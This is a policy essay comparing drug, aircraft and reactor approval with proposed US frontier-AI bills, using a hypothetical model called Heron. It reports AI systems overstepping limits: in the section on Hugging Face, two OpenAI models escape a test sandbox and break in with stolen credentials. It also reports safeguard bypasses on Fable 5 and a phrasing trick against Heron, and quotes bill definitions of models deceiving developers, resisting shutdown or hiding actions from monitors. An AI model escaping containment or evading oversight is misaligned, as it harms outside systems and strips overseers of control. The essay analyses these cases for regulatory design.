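Since 1962, federal law has required companies to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA took that to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997, the agency has also been allowed to accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works or results from similar drugs.

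In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made one pivotal trial the default for approval (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the statute did not change. In June the FDA issued a nonbinding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former top FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

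Requiring a second successful trial keeps out useless drugs but also rejects some that work. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 drugs entering final trials work, and that each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5 percent of the time, a common statistical standard. If the FDA requires two successful trials, it approves 405 working drugs and probably no useless ones. If it requires one, it approves 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones, minus any that the confirmatory evidence exposes. Patients then get 45 more working drugs along with the 12 useless ones, which may well be better for them overall. The case for requiring only one trial would be much weaker if each of the 12 could cause a catastrophe.

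### What accelerated approval trades away

For serious conditions, the FDA can approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but isn't itself that benefit. A shrinking tumor, for example, may not mean patients live longer. Patients get the drug years earlier, and the company has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards.

Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, shows how long a mistaken approval can last. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, based largely on a trial with 463 women. About 36 percent of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. In 2019, the confirmatory trial, with more than 1,700 women, found that the drug neither reduced early births nor made the babies healthier. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the company contested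 this, and the approval ended only in April 2023. The drug had been on sale for 12 years, four of them after the larger trial found no benefit. Congress had by then passed a law letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

Heron's score on 40 chemistry tasks is also a surrogate endpoint, because the outcome officials care about is attacks. The laboratory trial with novices suggested that good test scores don't guarantee practical success. An approval based on Heron's score would therefore resemble accelerated approval, except that nobody could run the confirmatory trial.

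The main weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a drug's side effects fall on the people who take it, so a trial can count them, whereas Heron's victims may never have used it. If one user in a million wants to build a weapon, a trial with 3,000 users would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including one, and the researchers would have to stop that person anyway.

In *Lessons from the FDA Model* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, finds the FDA most useful as a source of lessons, not as a road map for AI. It argues that regulators need to evaluate safety and efficacy together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk without asking whether the systems work. Efficacy matters under the FRONTIER Act because its benchmark weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. A drug company has to prove its drug's benefits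 in a trial, but nothing in that benchmark stops Larkfield from estimating its model's benefits itself.

### Aircraft: the maker's staff check for the government

The FAA approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first settle which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. Calculations, laboratory tests and flight tests follow. Every aircraft the company builds must then match the approved design. If the company changes the design, it needs an amended certificate, and the review focuses on the changes.

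The agency's guidance for airliners sets stricter limits for worse failures. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while one in the milder "major" category may happen up to once in 100,000. So how engineers rate a failure determines how much protection the design needs against it.

The FAA leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, whom it authorizes to review and approve work on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and the agency would need a far larger staff without them. An AI licensing office might want the same help. If CAISI couldn't keep up with the tests, it could authorize employees of Larkfield and other developers to run some of them.

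The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong with this arrangement. The aircraft received its amended certificate on 8 March 2017 as the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

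Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" failure, assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about that result and didn't report it to the agency. The assumption about pilots mattered because safety rules allow a "major" failure to be 10,000 times more likely than one that could destroy the aircraft.

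The majority staff of the House committee investigated for 18 months and published their conclusions in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors they identified:

- pressure to keep production on schedule while competing with Airbus
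- faulty assumptions about design and performance
- a culture of concealment at Boeing
- conflicts of interest among the employees who represented the FAA
- Boeing's influence over the agency's oversight

Delegation explains only part of this. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Government testers would not have prevented that, because the overruled experts already worked for the government. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, complained that the aircraft had been compliant but still wasn't safe.

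In January 2020, a panel of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation and doubted that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees act on the agency's behalf and barred managers from interfering with their work.

### Reactors: putting a number on a rare accident

The NRC has the hardest problem of the three, because the accidents it tries to prevent almost never happen. It relies partly on probabilistic risk assessment, a method for working out what can go wrong at a plant, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains the method and defends the agency's use of it.

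Analysts begin with a disturbance and follow each combination of breakdowns and human errors that could let the reactor core overheat. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year on average. Each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and the staff fail to restore power in time one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, this sequence damages the core 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 times a year, or twice in a million years.

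It is optimistic to assume that the two generators fail independently. If one generator failure in 20 comes from something that disables both, such as a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 730, and the sequence damages the core nearly seven times in a million years. The first full study of this kind, published in 1975, drew attention to these shared causes. Later studies showed how much a total loss of power contributed to the danger, and in 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to be able to withstand such a loss for a set time.

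Adding up the frequencies of all the accident sequences gives the core-damage frequency, the average number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for the safety goals it set in 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people each year, the limit for reactor accidents is 5 in 10 million a year.

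The matching goal for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC doesn't treat it as a pass mark. According to one of the agency's policy papers, the safety goals serve a general purpose and are not for deciding individual licenses. Siu and colleagues likewise describe risk estimates as one consideration among several, along with safety margins and independent layers of defense.

### What makes the reactor numbers credible

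Experience with whole reactors can't confirm that a plant meets the goal. To be 95 percent confident that the core-damage rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the NRC would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a core-damage accident. American light-water reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years when Siu and colleagues wrote, with one such accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Most of the evidence for reactor risk estimates comes from data on individual parts. Plants have many similar pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. The NRC compared the failure rates in earlier assessments with operating records and found them broadly consistent.

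| Source of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Assessments of 61 US reactors | 0.000004 to 0.0001, with a median of about 0.00005 |
| US accident record alone | About 0.0003, with a 90% range of 0.00001 to 0.0008 |
| Worldwide accident record | 0.0001 to 0.002, depending on which accidents and reactors count |

The American record alone suggests a rate about six times the median assessment. Siu and colleagues reply that reactors differ and have improved since 1979, so past accidents are a poor guide to any particular plant today. This is fair, although all four work for the agency whose method they are defending. The median assessment falls inside the range from the American record, so the two are consistent, but the record is too short to show that the assessments are right.

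In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists found the results overly optimistic. It objected that plant owners do the calculations, that the NRC set no minimum standards for this work, and that the calculations leave out the used fuel in storage pools. The NRC has since endorsed an industry standard for the calculations. It also keeps its own models of every operating commercial US reactor, so its staff can check an owner's figures.

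Even good assessments leave a lot out. In older studies that gave a full range, the high estimate was typically at least about ten times the low one, and Siu and colleagues note that such ranges usually exclude errors in the models themselves. They also exclude deliberate attacks, and deliberate misuse is most of the problem for Heron. Publishing a pump's failure rate doesn't make the pump fail more often, but attackers who learn that one trick gets past Larkfield's filter will all use it, so the filter's measured failure rate could be useless within a month.

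### What frontier AI has in 2026

| What approval relies on | Medicines | Aircraft | Reactors | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable product | Yes | Yes, with approval for changes | Yes, with review of changes | No. Developers update models often, and users can alter open weights |
| An agreed measure of harm | Deaths, illness and side effects | Crashes, and limits on failure rates | Core-damage frequency | No. Tests for hacking come closest |
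| Failure data | Trials and reports from doctors | Flight records and crash investigations | Component records, very few accidents | Little. Some states require incident reports, but no federal law does |
| Independent testing capacity | FDA analyzes company data | Partly delegated to manufacturers | NRC has its own models and inspectors | Partly. CAISI has $10 million a year and relies on voluntary access |
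| Power to withdraw | Yes, but slow if the company objects | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Yes, by ordering a shutdown | Partly. Officials can restrict hosted models but can't recall downloaded weights |

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 shows what happens when a government can withdraw a product without an agreed measure of harm. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes it as the first time government action had ended general access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had got around some of the safeguards. The company says it shut out all users because it couldn't reliably check their nationality.

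In its own tests, Anthropic then found that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could identify the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. If so, withdrawing the model removed very little danger, but the company had a strong incentive to play down the problem. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. The controls ended on 30 June, and users had the model back the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

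Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious such a bypass is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. With several other companies, it is drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to use?
- How easily can someone find it?

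These are sensible questions, and an official could have asked them on 12 June. But a scale written by the companies it applies to needs outside review before anyone relies on it to keep a model on sale.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the current informal process may be worse. Like the Center for American Progress, he objects to the lack of a public standard. He argues that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A published standard for AI would be worth having even if Congress never created a license.

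### Which lessons carry over

Congress can't copy these industries' pass marks for AI. Officials setting a limit such as one catastrophe in 10,000 model-years would have no component records to base it on and no way to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, so the limit would look more rigorous than it was.

The NRC's way of judging changes is more useful. When a plant owner proposes a change, the agency looks at how much it would alter the core-damage frequency, and regards an increase of up to one in a million per reactor-year as small. Many errors in the model affect both the before and after figures, so the difference is more reliable than either. Similarly, if a new monitor for Heron halves the share of would-be attackers who get past the safeguards, it halves the expected deaths, whether one person a year tries or a hundred do. An official could therefore require the monitor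 without first settling how many deaths to expect.

The 737 MAX case suggests safeguards for CAISI to use if it delegates tests to developers' staff. The law should require those employees to send raw results straight to CAISI, including results their managers dislike, and protect them from being fired for doing so. It should also require a written explanation whenever a senior official overrules the government's technical staff. Any assumption about what people will do also needs its own test. If Larkfield's case for Heron depends on its staff closing a dangerous account within an hour, testers should open such an account unannounced and time the response.

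The most valuable thing to borrow from medicines is the obligation to keep gathering evidence after a provisional approval. Makena's history also shows why delay should put the company at a disadvantage. The drug's approval continued until the FDA won the dispute, so the company could keep selling it while it objected. If Heron's approval instead lapsed on a fixed date unless new evidence supported it, Larkfield would have a reason to produce that evidence quickly.

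## Acting on new evidence after release

Suppose Heron has been on sale for six months when a graduate student finds a new way to phrase requests that gets it to give useful help with 26 of the 40 chemistry tasks. Heron did well in every test before release, and the model hasn't changed since. Larkfield has to decide whether to tell anyone about the finding, and any officials who hear about it have to decide whether to act before someone gets hurt.

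Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could test Heron again and send Larkfield a report, but it couldn't make the company withdraw the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend Heron if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let officials act only after certain kinds of incident had occurred.

### What developers would have to report

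The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone steals or alters the model's weights, or gets access to them without permission.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

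The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

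The student's discovery doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident, so Larkfield wouldn't have to report it. The licensed assessor (IVO) of a very large developer would have to file a new report if the discovery overturned its earlier finding, but smaller developers have no IVO. Congress could add a fifth kind of incident, the discovery of a new way around the safeguards on a dangerous ability. This category would need a severity threshold, or companies would have to report every trivial trick. The four questions that Anthropic and other companies are developing to rate such tricks would be a reasonable starting point.

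The public would learn little from these reports. From January 2028, Congress and the president would receive a yearly summary with combined, anonymous information. The bill also doesn't require a developer to warn the victim when its agents break into another company's network, but adding one sentence to the bill could create that requirement.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, but officials could still act only on large events. They might therefore read about dozens of escapes and have no power to order a change after any of them.

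Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, so states could fill some of these gaps. A state could then require Larkfield to report the student's discovery.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary would normally first tell Larkfield about the problem and give it a chance to respond and fix it. The Secretary could skip this step only by explaining in writing why the danger was too close to allow it. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The table shows the longest timetable if Larkfield contests the order.

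| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Latest day for Congress to receive a copy, if the Secretary issued the order on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for Larkfield to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

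At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean evidence that supports a reasonable belief, which is well short of proof. The Secretary could pick the hearing officer.

A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons behind it. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on the facts at that point. Every order must state what would end it. Larkfield could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

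If there is no ruling by the hearing deadline on day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, which requires a provisional order still in force, or issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the hearing officer is slow, a dangerous model could therefore go back on sale. Congress could let a judge extend the provisional order for a week or two when the Secretary has a good reason for the delay.

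An order can be limited to particular users, uses or channels, or to the period when a named safeguard is missing, so it doesn't have to shut Heron down. For instance, the Secretary could forbid advanced chemistry help through the public website until Larkfield had a monitor that could detect the student's trick. By default, an order also covers modified versions of Heron and later models trained largely on Heron's outputs, so Larkfield couldn't avoid the order by releasing a copy under another name.

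Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, which is more than Larkfield's annual revenue of about $3 billion. Anyone who violated an order willfully could spend up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Hospitals and companies that relied on Heron might therefore wait 45 days for an official explanation of why it had stopped working. If the Secretary published a short notice on the first day, they would know whether to prepare for a long interruption. The notice wouldn't need to describe the dangerous technique.

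According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applies this limit to the president too. A company could ask a court to block any restriction that bypassed the procedure.

The strength of this protection depends on the reason officials give. If the FRONTIER Act had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could have argued that its export controls on Anthropic's models addressed foreign access in general, not an imminent catastrophe. A court would have had to work out the government's real reason. Congress could close this loophole by applying the same procedure to any order that takes a frontier model away from its American users.

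### A power to order repairs

Under the July bill, Larkfield could decline to fix a weakness that was serious but not an emergency, so the Secretary would be tempted to interpret "imminent" too broadly.

A corrective order would require the company to fix a named problem by a set date without taking the model off the market. Larkfield might get 14 days to block the student's technique and another seven to show government testers that the fix worked. If it missed the deadline, officials could limit the affected ability. Such an order could require less evidence than a suspension, because a mistaken order to repair a filter does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown. The final text of Trahan's revised bill should include this power.

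The same goes for the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it in November, according to Lau and colleagues. How well an emergency power in such a bill would work depends on details that have to be written into the statute, such as how long an order lasts, who has to prove what, and when a judge can step in.

Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. When AI systems malfunction, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and government to find out why and inform Congress. That could help Congress draft legislation, but a caucus can't order a company to hand over its records.

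### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. Without these means, a company might be unable to carry out an order to stop a model, a problem the FRONTIER Act leaves to developers.

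The bill would apply to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵, somewhat below the usual federal threshold. If the price halved, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and the bill would not cover a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year, so it could correct for falling prices.

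DHS could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. These losses of control count even if no one has died. Covered incidents also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Heron's new weakness wouldn't count until someone had used it and caused that many deaths or that much damage, because the model would still be under Larkfield's control.

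| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| What the Secretary must find | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit |
| If the Secretary doesn't answer the company in time | The provisional order lapses | The company's petition fails |
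| Largest penalty for defying it | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS might slow a model down or disable one ability. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and DHS would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Because the order would have no expiry date, a company whose request was denied would have to persuade a court to lift it or wait for DHS to do so. A 30-day limit, renewable on new evidence, would make DHS keep checking whether the order was still necessary.

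The bill can't do much about downloaded models, because a company can switch off only its own servers. A kill switch would be most useful for models whose weights the developer keeps private. In August, Lieu pointed to hacks by such "advanced closed-weight models" in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would void other federal orders issued against a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law authorizing them expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention that section, so a developer could challenge a DHS order in the worst emergencies. The sponsors should add the cross-reference or give both powers to one department.

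### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident during one of OpenAI's own tests gave these proposals their urgency. In July 2026, two of the company's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share models and data. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports OpenAI's account that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced system still in internal testing. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw while pursuing a narrow test objective.

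| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Testing by the Energy Department, if it knew about the models | No power to stop an internal test | No incident report; possible new tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety plan; IVO review of internal use | Suspension if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours; possible extra assessment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutdown for covered systems | An order only if the break-in counted as a covered incident | Report within 15 days, on the same condition |

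S. 2938's ban on deployment wouldn't have applied to an internal test. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have had to review OpenAI's precautions for such tests. It could have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, who would notice, and how quickly, though it couldn't have been expected to find a software flaw that nobody knew about.

Nobody could have issued an order in time without knowing whose agents were responsible. Senator Sanders' office claims that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would have started only when OpenAI had enough facts to suspect an incident, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. A rule requiring developers to monitor agents live during tests, and to stop them automatically if they reach an outside network, might have ended the attack much sooner.

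The FRONTIER Act would clearly have required OpenAI to report a loss of control once it knew. An emergency order is less certain, because the Secretary would have needed to find that running the models again risked an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The break-in showed that the models could attack a real company without help, but it caused far less harm than that. The Secretary would have found it easier to justify a narrow order, forbidding large groups of agents to run until outsiders had checked the new sandbox, than a suspension of both models.

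Anadolu Agency notes that the AI Kill Switch Act generally excludes events during structured testing, so the break-in might not have triggered it. OpenAI could have argued that the episode was part of an evaluation. The government would have had a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's network was not one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. The bill may also not have covered the unreleased system, because a company becomes subject to it through technology that it sells, and the bill doesn't clearly state whether the company's duties then extend to models that earn no revenue.

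A bill introduced because of this attack should cover another like it. Its sponsors could end the exemption as soon as a system under test reaches any computer that its testers don't control, and could explicitly cover unreleased models.

### Should an official or a judge act first?

In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill wouldn't let the Commerce Department suspend a model without asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The danger would have to be imminent and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports criticism that the draft's threshold, $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or badly hurt, is high. The FRONTIER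 Act uses almost the same figures, so the criticism applies to it too.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models to a government order in June, but that experience is also a fair reason to want a judge involved.

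Whether a judge should review a suspension before or after it takes effect depends on how fast the harm could happen. Heron brings its users $300 million a year in benefits, so an unfounded 45-day suspension would cost them about $37 million. Suppose that when the danger is real, it adds $1 billion a year in expected harm. Waiting two days for a judge would then cost about $5.5 million. Asking judges first would be worthwhile if more than about one request in eight was unfounded, assuming judges reliably rejected unfounded requests and approved sound ones.

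Waiting for a judge is much harder to justify when agents are already loose. If each day brought a 5 percent chance of a $20 billion disaster, a two-day delay would add $2 billion in expected losses, and requiring a judge's approval first would make sense only if nearly every request was unfounded.

Congress could therefore let the Secretary, acting alone, suspend a model for seven days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer can bring constitutional claims at any time but can't get a judge to examine the evidence until there is a final order, which could take 45 days.

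### Revising the rules

Emergency orders apply to one model at a time, but new evidence can also show that a rule itself is wrong. The bills differ in who may change their rules and how often.

| Rule | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: which models it covers | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Any time |
| S. 2938: plan for permanent oversight | Energy Secretary | At least yearly, until the program expires after seven years |
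| FRONTIER Act: size thresholds | Under Secretary, upward only | Review at least every two years |
| FRONTIER Act: minimum contents of safety plans | Under Secretary | Review at least yearly |
| FRONTIER Act: a developer's own plan | The developer | Review at least yearly |
| AI Kill Switch Act: which companies and systems it covers | DHS | Yearly |

Leaving S. 2938's definition to Congress protects developers by preventing one department from suddenly expanding it, but Congress has taken years over much simpler AI questions. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let Larkfield weaken its own plan at any time. Larkfield would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval if the plan still met the minimum requirements. The yearly auditor would then check Larkfield against the weaker plan.

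Even a quick regulator would lag behind the models, because a higher threshold under the FRONTIER Act couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after publication. Such a delay is fair when a rule adds to a company's work, but the Under Secretary can change the thresholds only in ways that would relieve companies of duties.

S. 2938's expiry date is useful because Congress would have to look at the results before renewing the program, but testing could also end because of an unrelated political fight. For a standing safety program, a scheduled review with a vote in both chambers is safer than automatic expiry. Emergency orders, however, should expire unless someone renews them, because they restrict one company based on evidence that goes out of date quickly.

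Some reassessments follow from changes to the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a new report before or when it deploys a substantially modified model, and the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of a very large developer. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in "how such model is deployed", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Read literally, this definition excludes further training that makes Heron much better at chemistry, if customers use it as before. But the bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests training should count. The Under Secretary's regulations could settle this, but it would be safer for Congress to add "or in its capabilities" to the definition of a substantial modification.

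### What a court would examine

Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge reviewing a final order against Heron could set it aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful, which is the usual standard for decisions by federal agencies. The judge wouldn't run new tests or decide whether the model was dangerous.

The judge would start with the agency's record, meaning the evidence the Secretary had when deciding. If government testers found a second weakness a week after the order, Commerce couldn't use that result to defend the order, although it could use it to support a renewal. So Commerce should finish its most important tests, and document how it did them, before it signs a final order.

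The Secretary must also have reasoned sensibly from that evidence. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found that federal regulators had acted arbitrarily in scrapping a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulators scrapped it because manufacturers planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach. Even if those belts were useless, the regulators hadn't explained why they didn't require airbags instead.

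An order against Heron could fail in the same way. If the only evidence concerned chemistry, Larkfield would ask why the Secretary had suspended the whole model when the law allowed an order limited to chemistry help. The Secretary might have a good answer, such as evidence that the monitor couldn't recognize disguised chemistry questions, but the written finding would need to include it.

Courts defer more to agencies on technical judgments. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which concerned predictions about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. If government testers got dangerous help from Heron and Larkfield's experts didn't, a judge would probably accept a careful explanation of why the government's tests were better. The Secretary would risk losing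 in court if the finding ignored Larkfield's results, or if government testers had used an old version of the filter. A finding that rests on three successes in ten runs should also state how little can be concluded from ten runs.

Judges no longer defer in that way on what a law means. For forty years, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge would now decide independently whether a disaster that might happen in three years is "imminent". Agencies keep more discretion where Congress has clearly given them a question to settle, as the FRONTIER Act does by telling the Under Secretary to write criteria for substantial modifications. Vague definitions are therefore riskier for regulators now, and Congress has more reason to define "imminent" and "loss of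 control" itself.

The Secretary's finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging imminent risk, and the assessment must apply those methods. A Secretary who wanted freedom to act could therefore publish nothing, and Larkfield would learn the standard only when it received the order. Publishing nothing might weaken the Secretary's case in court, because a judge would be more likely to suspect that officials made up the standard for one unpopular company. Congress should require the Secretary to publish methods within a year and to explain any departure from them.

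Classified tests are even harder to defend. At the hearing, the Secretary must give Larkfield "all information" behind the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified information. If the key evidence is a nuclear laboratory's classified questions and Heron's answers, the Secretary would have to disclose them to Larkfield or leave them out. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company facing a forced sale of wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The court did not require the government to disclose classified material.

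Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI models. Larkfield would receive an unclassified summary that gave the type of danger and the number of attempts and successes. Lawyers and scientists with security clearances would examine the full tests on Larkfield's behalf, and the judge would read them in private. Larkfield's engineers might still struggle to fix a weakness that nobody could describe to them, so at least one would need a clearance too.
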